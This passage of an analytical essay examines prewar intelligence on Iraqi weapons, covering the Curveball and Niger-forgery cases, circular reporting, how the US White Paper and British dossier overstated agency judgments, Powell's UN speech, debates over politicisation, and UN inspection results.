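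The subordinate said she then took her doubts to James Pavitt, the head of CIA operations, who told her the decision belonged to the analysts. Pavitt did not recall the meeting but agreed that this would have been his view. Defense HUMINT had taken the same position, so the question of who Curveball was fell to the analysts, who were least able to answer it.

On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany reported that the BND had not been able to verify Curveball's information, and urged "the most serious consideration" before anyone used it on such an important subject. Accounts of the following week conflict. The division chief said that he crossed Curveball's material out of a draft of Powell's speech, told John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, that Curveball might be a fabricator, and mentioned the problem to George Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin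 remembered no such meeting, though two colleagues recalled the division chief telling them about it. Tenet said that they did not discuss Curveball on the call. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, though perhaps not in full, but found no evidence that CIA leaders told Powell about them.

Four days after the speech, and more than five weeks before the invasion, UN inspectors visited Djerf al-Naddaf and found that the wall was permanent.

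### The defector nobody recalled

The discredited defector was a former Iraqi major. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam, brought him to the DIA in February 2002. He said Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories. The officer who questioned him suspected that someone had coached him, but Defense HUMINT called him reliable in the report it sent out. In May, after the CIA and a foreign intelligence service had both judged him a fabricator, Defense HUMINT issued a notice saying so.

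The DIA did not withdraw the report or attach the notice to it. Analysts who came across the report had to remember the notice and recognise that it applied to this source, which was not always clear from a report's text. By July the agencies were using his story again. The October estimate took it from a *Vanity Fair* article that had quoted him as an unnamed defector. Recalling the DIA's report might therefore not have been enough, unless analysts had also realised that the magazine's defector was the same man.

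A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended the meetings on 2 and 3 February 2003 where Powell's team checked his speech. He did not object to the major's story because he did not know who its source was. The service later began to reissue such reports with the warning attached. When the commission reported in 2005, the agencies still could not trace electronically which finished papers had relied on a particular source.

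### The uranium contract

The Niger claim concerned yellowcake, a concentrated form of uranium ore that needs much more processing before it can be used in a weapon. In October 2001, the CIA reported that Niger had agreed to ship several tons to Iraq. In February 2002, it issued a second report with what it called the "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons. Both reports relied on information from a foreign intelligence service. It was widely reported to be Italy's, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. A third report based on information from the same service followed in March.

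The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, doubted the story from the start because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's uranium mines and Iraq would have had trouble hiding such a large shipment. Analysts at the CIA and DIA were more impressed, mainly by the detail in the February report.

Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, and the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador with contacts in Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no such contract. He added that he had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium, but had let the matter drop because of UN sanctions. INR thought Wilson's findings supported its doubts. Most other analysts thought the findings made the original reports more believable.

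The officer in charge of the nuclear section of the October estimate kept the claim out of the key judgments but included it in the body for completeness, so that "nobody can say we didn't connect the dots". INR called the claim "highly dubious", but staff accidentally moved this dissent during reformatting to an annex on the aluminum tubes, about 60 pages away. That same week, the CIA asked the White House to remove the uranium claim from a speech Bush was to give in Cincinnati, because the evidence was weak, and the White House did so.

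### The sixteen words

On 9 October 2002, two days after the Cincinnati speech, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome copies of the contract documents, for which a seller had wanted 15,000 euros. An INR analyst noticed that the stamp on them looked odd. The same stamp appeared on an accompanying paper about a joint military campaign by Iraq, Iran and others against the major powers, which he found completely implausible. INR distributed copies to other agencies a week later, and someone at the CIA filed one in a vault.

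The CIA's nuclear analysts already had the "verbatim text" and did not expect to learn more from the documents, so they did not ask for them. But the text alone gave them no letterhead, stamp or signature to examine. The analysts did not obtain copies until mid-January 2003, after the INR analyst had written to colleagues that the agreement was probably a hoax.

On 28 January, in his State of the Union address, Bush said that the British government "has learned" that Saddam "recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa", a sentence that became known as the sixteen words. The White House cited Britain because its September dossier had already made a similar claim publicly. The CIA official who discussed the passage with the White House was worried about exposing sources and did not question whether the claim was true. Nobody at the agency asked for the claim to be removed,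 and Tenet had not read the speech. Powell heard about the doubts while preparing his own speech and left the uranium claim out.

Bush's sentence referred to an attempt to buy uranium, so a forged sales contract does not prove it false. The Butler review of British intelligence found that Britain had other information, about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999, and called the sentence well founded. But in June 2003 the CIA told Tenet that without the forged documents there was not enough reporting to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad.

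### How the IAEA recognised the forgeries

The IAEA asked Washington for its evidence on 6 January 2003 and received the documents on 4 February, along with a warning that the Americans had questions about some of the claims. Voice of America reported that the agency compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. By 3 March the agency had concluded that the documents were forged.

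Many of the faults were crude. The *Case Study* lists misspelled words, wrong official titles and a reference to an out-of-date law. CNN (2003) reported that one letter had a "childlike" signature for the president, and that another, dated October 2000, bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office 14 years earlier. The papers also mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Spotting this kind of mistake did not require the originals, since the forgeries' errors also appeared in the "verbatim text" that the CIA had circulated in February 2002.

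ElBaradei, the agency's head, told the Security Council on 7 March that the documents were "in fact not authentic" and that "these specific allegations are unfounded" (quoted in Penketh, 2003, *Baradei says US reports were false*). CIA analysts wrote in a short note dated 11 March, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), that they did not dispute his conclusion.

The DIA was slower to give up the claim. On 8 March it told the defense secretary that other intelligence, including Wilson's findings and a Navy report of uranium for Iraq in a warehouse in Benin, pointed to a deal with Niger. An American officer had visited the warehouse in December and seen what looked like bales of cotton.

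### Circular reporting

In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France also believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. This seemed valuable confirmation, since a French-led company ran Niger's uranium mines. On 4 March 2003 the US government learned that France had based its view on the same documents. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, where a single report arrives by several routes and the reader mistakes it for several reports that agree.

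The effect of the mistake is easy to calculate with likelihood ratios. Suppose an analyst starts at even odds and each report has a ratio of 3.

| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 3 | 75% |
| Three independent reports | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 96% |
| Three copies of one report | 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 | 75% |

Odds of 27 to 1 are a probability of 27 ÷ 28, or 96 per cent. The analyst can multiply the ratios only if the reports do not depend on one another. Copies add nothing because other services will pass on the original whether or not it is true. If the original turns out to be a forgery that provides no evidence either way, the analyst's belief should return to 50 per cent, however many copies are in the file.

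The Curveball case had the same weakness. The December summary treated foreign services' agreement as support for Curveball, but those services had been judging the same man's reports. The commission found a similar effect in the president's daily briefing, where frequent items on one topic looked like mounting evidence even when they all came from one source. After the invasion, American forces found two trailers. Curveball was shown photographs and picked out parts that he said resembled those on the mobile plants he had described. In May 2003 the CIA presented the trailers as evidence of a hidden biological programme. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

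Secrecy makes such repetition hard to detect. The CIA's Niger reports identified their source only as a foreign government service, and the CIA did not know how that service had obtained the information. An analyst in that position cannot tell whether a second service is relying on the same person or document.

### Who knew, and when

| Claim | Known to be false before the invasion by | Doubted before the invasion by | Formal withdrawal |
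|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball's mobile plants | Curveball | German and CIA officers | May 2004 |
| The major's mobile laboratories | The major; the CIA and Defense HUMINT had judged him a fabricator by May 2002 | The officer who first questioned him | Fabrication notice in May 2002, but no recall |
| The Niger contract | The forger; the IAEA by 3 March 2003 and the CIA by 11 March | INR, which suspected forgery from October 2002 | April 2003 |

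The inquiries did not establish that any official knew before the war that Curveball was lying. CIA analysts who went to Iraq in 2003 learned from his former supervisors that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the project began. His relatives said he had been abroad during the supposed accident in 1998, and travel records confirmed it. By the end of October the analysts were reporting that his story was "all false", but CIA managers were reluctant to admit it. In March 2004 the Germans finally let the CIA question him, and he could not explain the wall.

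The CIA guessed that Curveball had lied to win asylum, and found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress had directed him. In February 2011 he admitted to *The Guardian* that he had made up his story, saying he did it "to topple the regime". He may have had both motives, although by then he had good reason to emphasize the political one. The FBI was still trying to find out who had forged the Niger documents when the commission reported in 2005.

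The major's case shows most clearly that people inside the American government knew a source was unreliable. Nine months after the notice about him, Powell told the Security Council that an Iraqi major who had defected "confirmed" that the mobile laboratories existed.

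## How the intelligence was presented, and whether leaders lied

Powell promised the Security Council "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence". His audience could not check this, because the reports behind his speech were secret. Governments and inquiries have since released enough of the secret material to compare it with the American White Paper of October 2002, the British dossier of September 2002, and the speech itself. All three conveyed more certainty than the intelligence supported. It is harder to establish why the doubts disappeared, and people who have read the same papers still disagree.

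### The American White Paper

On 4 October 2002, a week before Congress voted on the use of force, the CIA published an unclassified white paper called *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. People without a security clearance could read only this paper. Members of Congress could also read the classified estimate, which the agencies had finished three days earlier, but the *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond its five-page summary.

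The wording below comes from the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 side-by-side comparison of the two texts and from the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*.

| Subject | Classified estimate | White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" |
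| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons, but "little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminum tubes | The Energy Department thinks they are probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some" specialists think they are probably for conventional weapons |
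| Drones | The Air Force disagrees that their main purpose is to deliver chemical or biological agents | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological agents |
| Whether Saddam would share weapons with al-Qaida | Low confidence in any judgment | Not mentioned |

The national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, who oversaw the White Paper, told the committee that he had removed "we" for reasons of style. Nobody had yet decided which part of the government would sign the paper, so "we" would have referred to no one. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that these were assessments. The committee compared the paper with a similar one from 1998, which used "we" only once but still included phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq probably". The 2002 paper could therefore have omitted "we" and still expressed uncertainty.

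Officials gave a different reason for leaving out the names of the agencies that disagreed. They said that if Iraq learned American experts believed the tubes were for rockets, it would know that this cover story was plausible. But Iraq was already saying the tubes were for rockets. Without the names, readers could not know that the "some" who disagreed included the government's centrifuge experts. The word "most" was also misleading. Two of the four agencies on the CIA's side, the National Security Agency and the imagery agency NIMA, mainly collected intelligence and did not weigh all the sources together. The agencies that did split two against two on the tubes.

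The White Paper's most important omission was the agencies' judgment about when Saddam might attack the United States. In the estimate, they judged that for now he was "drawing a line short of" terrorist attacks on the country, and would probably attempt them only if he feared an attack that threatened his regime, or possibly for revenge. This was an argument against invading. The officials who left it out said that it fell outside the paper's scope, that they had little confidence in it, and that printing it would be "telling Saddam what we think he is thinking". Tenet did release the judgment on 7 October, in a letter to the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The White Paper's drafters also added a phrase about Iraq using biological agents "potentially against the US Homeland" that was not in the matching passage of the estimate.

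Some of the cuts made Iraq look less dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) lists several alarming claims that appeared only in the classified text, such as the judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. The drafters may have removed these claims to protect sources, but that does not explain why they also removed "we judge".

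The Senate committee concluded that the agencies had misrepresented their own judgments to the public. But it was the White House that had requested the agencies' public paper. Senior officials of the National Security Council, which coordinates the president's foreign policy, asked for it in May 2002, four months before senators asked for an estimate. Prados argues in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that this sequence supports the charge that the administration politicised the intelligence.

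### The British dossier

The British paper also began as a broader document, on weapons proliferation in North Korea, Iran, Libya and Iraq, which Blair's office commissioned in February 2002. Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, read a draft on 8 March and commented that it had "to show why there is an exceptional threat from Iraq" and did not quite do so yet. Ten days later he decided that a paper on Iraq alone should come out first. Officials then advised him that the evidence would not persuade the public of an imminent threat, and the government postponed the paper. The Iraq Inquiry found that no sudden change in Iraq's capabilities or intentions had prompted the new focus. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) considered the other three countries more worrying.

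Blair announced on 3 September that the government would publish its dossier after all, because of widespread press speculation that he and Bush had already decided on war. The government wanted the document to carry the JIC's authority, and the committee's chairman, John Scarlett, took charge of the drafting. Blair signed a foreword saying he believed the "assessed intelligence" had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons and still trying to develop nuclear ones.

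The JIC's own text did not support this. In the summary, the JIC judged that Iraq had continued to produce chemical and biological agents, but it did not claim that Iraq had continued to turn them into weapons by putting them into shells, bombs or warheads. On nuclear weapons, it cited attempts to buy equipment, the recall of specialists and the supposed search for uranium in Africa, but it also explained that Iraq could not build a bomb while sanctions remained effective. The drafters gave prominence to an outside institute's view that Iraq could assemble a bomb within months if it obtained the nuclear material abroad, but did not mention there that the government took a very different view.

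The government also did not make clear how strong the underlying intelligence was. The Butler review published a March 2002 assessment in which the JIC called the intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy". When Blair presented the dossier to the Commons that September, he called the intelligence picture "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

#### The 45 minutes

The dossier's most famous claim was that Iraq could have some of its chemical or biological weapons ready to use within 45 minutes of an order. It appeared four times, including in Blair's foreword. The claim rested on one line of reporting from an informant who was repeating what someone else had told him. The Senate Intelligence Committee describes what appears to be the same report, which reached Washington from a foreign intelligence service in September 2002. According to that report, moving the munitions into place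 took 20 minutes on average and 45 at most.

The 45-minute claim concerned short-range battlefield munitions, but the dossier did not say so. Some British newspapers reported that Iraqi missiles could hit British bases in Cyprus at 45 minutes' notice. Geoff Hoon, the defence secretary, later told a judicial inquiry that he had known the claim was about battlefield weapons and had not corrected the press. Blair told the Commons in February 2004 that when Parliament voted for war, he had not known that the claim was only about battlefield weapons. By October 2004 the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) had withdrawn the intelligence report behind the claim.

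#### The experts who objected

Brian Jones, who ran the branch of defence intelligence that dealt with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, objected in writing on 19 September that the dossier was too certain. His chemical weapons expert did the same the next day. Their superiors relied on a new SIS report of 11 September, which the service had not shown to Jones's experts, and the chief of defence intelligence approved the dossier. SIS withdrew that report as well, in July 2003.

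The Iraq Inquiry found no evidence that the other members of the JIC knew about the two objections, or that Blair's office improperly influenced the text. But it criticised the JIC for not telling Blair that the intelligence had established nothing "beyond doubt". Blair's office had sent Scarlett the foreword and expected the committee to point out any errors. Jones later wrote a book, *Failing Intelligence*, about what the Federation of American Scientists calls his "mostly unsuccessful attempts" to register his doubts.

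### Powell's speech

Powell's speech grew out of a CIA reply to Iraq's weapons declaration of December 2002. The National Security Council thought the first version had too little detail and asked for more. In late January, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the council still considered the nuclear case weak. Powell then spent several days at CIA headquarters going through the draft. INR gave him a list of 38 weak or unsubstantiated items, and his team removed or changed 28 of them. CIA analysts said that he wanted only solid intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he set out to deceive.

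Even so, much of what he kept went further than the reports behind it.

| What Powell told the Council | What the intelligence supported |
|---|---|
| "We know from sources" that a brigade was dispersing launchers and biological warheads | One CIA report of missiles carrying an "unknown biological agent", which INR called highly questionable |
| Chemical weapons had passed through the al-Musayyib depot for "at least three years" | Possible chemical shipments, in spring 2002 only |
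| An informant confirmed the movement of chemical weapons there "at that time" | An informant described possible movements between August and November |
| Iraq scraped away the depot's topsoil to hide evidence | Analysts noted that this is a common fire precaution, though it could also hide evidence |
| Satellites "almost never" saw truck convoys at a certain vaccine institute | Several imagery analysts thought the traffic was routine |

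Powell also said that Iraq was trying to make magnets that weighed the same as those in its old centrifuges. The weight did match some of the old magnets, but those old magnets contained a different, stronger alloy. The Energy Department knew of no centrifuge that used magnets of the new alloy weighing less than 60 grams, and Iraq wanted to make them at 20 to 30 grams. The old centrifuge was also far too wide to use the aluminum tubes, so the evidence from the magnets and the evidence from the tubes were inconsistent.

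Powell told the Council that experts disagreed about the purpose of the tubes. He did not identify the dissenting experts, and he said the Iraqis shared their view. He also kept the claim that the tubes were far more precise than the United States required for comparable rockets, although INR had told him that an American rocket had similar tolerances.

One of Powell's claims did closely match the intelligence. Two reports said that Saddam had authorised commanders to use chemical weapons, and Powell repeated this. It was still misleading, because Iraq had no chemical weapons.

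The CIA agreed to everything in the final draft of Colin Powell's UN speech. The Senate Intelligence Committee therefore put much of the blame on the agency, concluding that a good deal of the information it had supplied or cleared was "overstated, misleading, or incorrect".

### The president's daily briefing

Bush got much of his intelligence from the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles the CIA prepared each morning. When Senator Richard Lugar pointed out in September 2002 that the president had no estimate on Iraq, Tenet replied that he saw Bush "every morning, six days a week". The Silberman-Robb commission read the articles on Iraqi weapons and called them, if anything, "more alarmist and less nuanced" than the October estimate.

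The format was partly to blame. An article was a page or two long, had a striking headline and usually reported something new. Unlike an estimate, it did not have to include other agencies' dissents. A report that repeated an earlier one could still get a headline, but a month with no new information about the tubes would not. The commission thought the CIA seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep its most important customer interested.

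Bush heard about some of the doubts. The journalist Murray Waas reported in *National Journal* in 2006 that a one-page summary of the estimate, written for the president, mentioned that INR and the Energy Department thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. In his State of the Union address in January 2003, Bush called the tubes "suitable for nuclear weapons production" and did not mention the disagreement. The White House refused to show the daily articles to the Senate Intelligence Committee, so the committee could not establish how fully the agencies had informed him.

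### Whether analysts gave in to pressure

The Silberman-Robb commission invited analysts to report political pressure anonymously. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation*, it found "no evidence of politicization" of the weapons assessments, even under a broad definition that covers slanting a judgment to please policymakers. The Senate Intelligence Committee had reached the same conclusion about the weapons assessments in 2004, after interviewing more than 200 people. An internal CIA review had mentioned "significant pressure" to find a connection between Iraq and al-Qaida. Richard Kerr, the retired CIA deputy director who led the review, told the committee's staff that he had meant persistent questioning and had not found officials demanding a particular answer.

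These findings are good evidence that nobody ordered analysts to change their conclusions, but weaker evidence against subtler influence. A senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency told the committee that people "generally" understood which assessments the Pentagon's civilian leaders would welcome, but he could not name an Iraq assessment that had changed as a result. Ellen Laipson, who wrote the Arms Control Association's review and had helped manage the national estimates until 2002, thought the commission had asked too narrow a question. She argued that analysts are rewarded for being useful to policymakers, and that the policymakers in this administration openly disdained views that differed from their own.

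An email from the day before Powell's speech suggests how this atmosphere could affect officials. The only American official who had met Curveball wrote to the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force to warn against relying on him. The deputy chief invited the official to discuss it, but added that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said", and that "the Powers That Be" were probably not very interested in whether Curveball knew what he was talking about. The deputy chief later told the committee that he had learned war was coming from the *Washington Post*, that nobody had pressured him, and that he had been trying to calm a friend. If this is true, an official can lose interest in a warning without being told to, because he thinks the decision has already been made.

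The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) lists five signs of undue influence: Vice President Dick Cheney's repeated visits to the CIA, officials' demands for raw intelligence, how quickly the agencies wrote the estimate, the number of dissents, and the Pentagon's separate intelligence operation. It says the shift in the agencies' judgments "suggests, but does not prove" politicisation. Two of these signs are weak. Democratic senators asked for the estimate shortly before the vote, which explains the hurry, and the dissents show that agencies could still disagree. The Pentagon operation is stronger evidence, because it shows officials bypassing agencies whose conclusions they disliked.

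### What officials said without support

Neither the commission nor the Senate's 2004 report covered how politicians used the intelligence. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, Republicans wanted to leave that question out, while Democrats wanted to examine the administration's statements. The Senate Intelligence Committee eventually examined them in *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008). It compared the claims in five major speeches by Bush, Cheney and Powell, and in other officials' statements, with the intelligence available at the time.

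Many of the claims passed. When Bush said in September 2002 that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, he was largely repeating what the agencies believed. The nuclear claims had support as well, but, as a congressional official put it in the Los Angeles Times' *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims*, they "didn't convey the disagreements". The committee's chairman, Rockefeller (2008), in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, named six claims or groups of claims that the intelligence did not support:

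- Iraq and al-Qaida were partners, or Iraq had given al-Qaida weapons training.
- Saddam was prepared to give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists for attacks on the United States.
- Postwar Iraq would be manageable, a picture that left out the agencies' concerns.
- Iraq was certainly producing chemical weapons, in statements that Bush and Cheney made before the October estimate.
- Iraq had weapons facilities buried too deep for conventional bombs, which Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told Congress.
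- Mohamed Atta, who led the hijackers of 11 September, had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague in 2001.

Whether officials overstated the intelligence on chemical weapons depends on when they spoke. On 26 August 2002, Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. The agencies were then less certain than he was. But in the estimate of 1 October they wrote, without qualification, that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". A CIA analyst who worked on the estimate later told Senate staff that "we judge" would have been more accurate. Officials who repeated Cheney's claim after the estimate was issued were faithfully reporting the intelligence.

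The administration also decided which intelligence the public could see. Rockefeller complained that it could declassify reports that helped its case, while anyone who disclosed contrary ones risked prosecution. His committee adopted the report by ten votes to five and made no finding about why officials had said things the intelligence did not support. The committee also left out statements by members of Congress, on the ground that they had less access to intelligence and were not the ones pushing for war. That excluded Rockefeller's own statement to the Senate in October 2002 that there was "unmistakable evidence" Saddam was working aggressively on nuclear weapons.

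### The Downing Street memo

As proof of deception, critics most often cite the minutes of a meeting Blair held on 23 July 2002, which the *Sunday Times* published in May 2005. Richard Dearlove, the head of SIS, had just returned from Washington. According to the minutes, he reported that Bush wanted to remove Saddam by force, with the combination of terrorism and WMD as the justification, but that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy".

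In British English, "fixed around" can mean attached to or arranged around, not necessarily falsified. Tenet wrote in his 2007 memoir that Dearlove told him he had been misquoted and had objected to the word "fixed" when he saw the draft. By Tenet's account, Dearlove thought that war was coming and that its real motives went beyond WMD. He also believed that the people around Cheney were "playing fast and loose with the evidence" and using the intelligence in an undisciplined way. On this account, the policy came before the evidence, even if no one falsified the intelligence.

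The rest of the minutes suggest that the people in the room believed the weapons were real, since they discussed what would happen if Saddam used them on the first day of the war. But they doubted that Iraq was an exceptional threat. Straw called the case "thin" and said that Iraq's capability was less than that of Libya, North Korea or Iran. The government then set out to persuade the public that the threat was exceptional.

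### Error, politicisation and public debate

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had studied intelligence failures for the CIA, mostly blamed honest error. In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), he argued that analysts relied less on particular reports than on how plausible it was that Saddam had the weapons. Given Saddam's history, no other explanation for his behaviour seemed to make sense, so weak reports looked convincing. Jervis thought better analysts would have been less certain but would probably still have concluded that Iraq had active programmes.

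The best evidence for this view is the dispute over al-Qaida. Administration officials pressed hardest for a link between Saddam and al-Qaida, and the agencies did not give them one. Analysts agreed with the politicians on weapons, where there was less argument. The CIA had also adopted its theory about the tubes by April 2001, months before the 11 September attacks. But plausibility cannot explain the differences between the estimate and the White Paper, which the agencies issued within three days of each other. Jervis himself accepted that the political climate encouraged analysts to be too certain.

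Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) attributes the growing certainty to politics. He argues that leaders are most likely to politicise intelligence when they have publicly committed to a controversial policy and need the agencies' authority to win support. The timing fits his argument, since Bush and Blair faced sceptical publics in the late summer of 2002 and the agencies in both countries produced firmer public documents within weeks. US agencies also raised their estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile at least fivefold during 2002.

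Part of this rise may instead have occurred because American agencies had greatly increased their efforts to collect information on Iraq. CIA informants supplied 90 reports in 2000, and more than 400 after the agency set up a new task force in 2001. Analysts who see more suspicious activity because more people are looking for it may think the activity itself has grown. Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee in 2004, said his staff had traced the judgments over many years and found that the reporting explained every change. That finding rules out crude interference, but it would not show whether analysts had begun to demand less proof for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones.

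Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, was the official who removed "we" from the White Paper. In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006), he wrote that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. He said analysts felt "a strong wind consistently blowing in one direction". The same year, he told PBS that the White Paper was meant to strengthen the case for war and that he regretted his part in it. Pillar had an interest in shifting blame from the agencies to the White House, but other evidence supports his main claim. The administration chose regime change at the end of 2001 and did not ask for an estimate of Iraq's weapons before senators did.

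Chaim Kaufmann focused more on why nobody stopped the exaggeration. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), he argued that free democratic debate, which should expose weak arguments for war, failed to do so in this case. The administration controlled the intelligence, the public trusted a president more than his critics on national security, and the press and the opposition did little to challenge him after 11 September. One of Kaufmann's tests for threat inflation is whether officials consistently choose the worst case on largely unrelated questions. If the errors about drones, tubes, trucks and al-Qaida had been honest, some of them should have understated the threat.

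The White Paper supports Kaufmann, since the public could hardly debate dissents that the agencies had hidden. The record of Congress supports him less well, because senators had the dissents in a classified document and most did not read them. Fear of looking weak before an election may explain why they didn't, but secrecy cannot.

The error theory explains the belief that Iraq had weapons much better than it explains the public documents of autumn 2002. That belief predated the Bush administration, and governments that opposed the war largely shared it. Political demand explains why officials produced the documents when they did, and probably also why nearly all the mistakes in them overstated the threat.

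### Which claims were false, overstated or believed

| Claim | What was wrong with it | Who believed it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile biological plants | False at the source | Powell and most analysts, but not several officers who knew about the informants |
| Uranium contract with Niger | False at the source | Many analysts, but not INR |
| Stocks of chemical and biological weapons | Overstated: officials presented an inference as a fact | Nearly everyone in both governments |
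| A revived nuclear programme | Overstated, mainly because of the tubes | Most agencies, but not INR |
| Weapons ready in 45 minutes | A doubtful report, which the drafters also stripped of its context | The JIC, which understood it to mean battlefield weapons |
| A partnership between Iraq and al-Qaida | Unsupported by the agencies' assessments | Some officials, perhaps, but not the agencies |

Whether leaders lied depends on which statement we consider. A lie is a statement the speaker thinks is false and makes in order to deceive. The evidence suggests that leaders sincerely believed the weapons existed. The Iraq Inquiry records that Blair later said he "genuinely believed" in the stockpiles, and it did not question this. Both governments also expected to find weapons after the invasion, and would have been foolish to stake their reputations on a search they knew would fail.

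"Beyond doubt" and "we know" are claims about the evidence, so Blair could believe that Iraq had the weapons and still misdescribe the intelligence. The JIC's assessments had warned him of its limits. The Iraq Inquiry noted that the foreword's wording was deliberately based on what Blair believed rather than on what the JIC had judged. That wording was at least a serious misrepresentation. It was a lie only if Blair understood the difference and meant to hide it, which is harder to show because the JIC had not objected to the wording.

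The case for deliberate deception is strongest on al-Qaida. The agencies had not exaggerated on that subject, so officials could not say they had merely trusted their experts. Cheney kept repeating the story about Atta in Prague although the agencies had never confirmed it. He may have convinced himself that they were wrong, and the Senate committee did not try to find out. Senator Ron Wyden asked whether Rumsfeld had been truthful about the buried facilities but did not call for charges without further investigation, according to 6abc's *White House misused intelligence*.

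Robin Cook, a former British foreign secretary who was still in the cabinet, showed that a minister could read the same intelligence and reach a different conclusion. He resigned on 17 March 2003 and told the Commons that Iraq "probably has no weapons of mass destruction in the commonly understood sense", by which he meant weapons able to strike a distant city. Yet even Cook thought Iraq probably had biological toxins and chemical shells. He disagreed with Blair about how dangerous they were and whether war over them had become urgent.

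## What the UN inspectors found and why they were overruled

In his resignation speech, which the Iraq Inquiry quotes, Cook also asked why Britain had to go to war that week, when UN inspectors were already blocking Saddam's weapons programme by their presence. By then the inspectors had spent almost four months checking on the ground what the intelligence agencies had inferred from satellite images and informants' stories. They had found some illegal missiles and a few empty chemical warheads, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no sign of a nuclear programme. They had told the Security Council that their work was not finished.

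### Powers and results

Resolution 1441 entitled the inspectors to go anywhere in Iraq without warning and to question people in private, inside the country or abroad. In mid-February 2003 UNMOVIC had about 100 inspectors in Iraq and the IAEA had 15. They could use eight helicopters, ground-penetrating radar and, from 17 February, American U-2 surveillance aircraft.

By the time inspectors left Iraq on 18 March, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new to inspectors, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The IAEA had carried out 237 at 148 sites, 27 of them new. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), dated 28 February, records that Iraq almost always let the teams in promptly. The teams never saw convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance which sites they would visit. They took more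 than 300 chemical and biological samples, and the results available by then matched Iraq's declarations.

The inspectors found 14 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical agents, and Iraq reported four more. Iraq said it had overlooked the first batch in 1991, but their bunker was fairly new, so someone must have moved them there within the previous few years. Blix (2003), in *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, accepted that Iraq might be telling the truth but said the warheads could also be "the tip of a submerged iceberg". Inspectors also found a litre or less of a chemical used to make mustard gas.

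### Leads from foreign intelligence

About a dozen governments gave intelligence to UNMOVIC, which used much of it in its inspections. Blix's *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* describes what the leads produced. One took inspectors to a scientist's home, where they found a box of some 3,000 pages, many of them about enriching uranium with lasers. Iraq said that researchers sometimes took papers home, but Blix suspected a deliberate effort to hide them. Other leads took inspectors to sites where they found nothing prohibited, though they found conventional weapons at some.

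The American estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile relied on truck traffic at ammunition depots. Blix told the Council that Iraq was moving conventional arms around the country, so this traffic did not have to involve WMD. He also questioned one of Powell's examples, a depot where analysts had identified chemical decontamination trucks. The two satellite pictures of the site were taken several weeks apart, and Iraq had declared the site and would have expected inspectors to visit. Blix said the movement of munitions there could "just as easily have been a routine activity".

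Inspectors looking for mobile biological plants found food-testing laboratories, workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment. They used radar to search for underground factories and found none. On 7 March, Blix told the Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors (*Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, 2003).

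If governments gave the inspectors their best leads, the poor results were a warning about the intelligence as a whole. Some critics alleged that governments withheld usable leads. If so, the results prove less, but any government that withheld its best evidence had little basis for blaming Iraqi deception when inspectors found nothing.

### The Al Samoud 2 missiles

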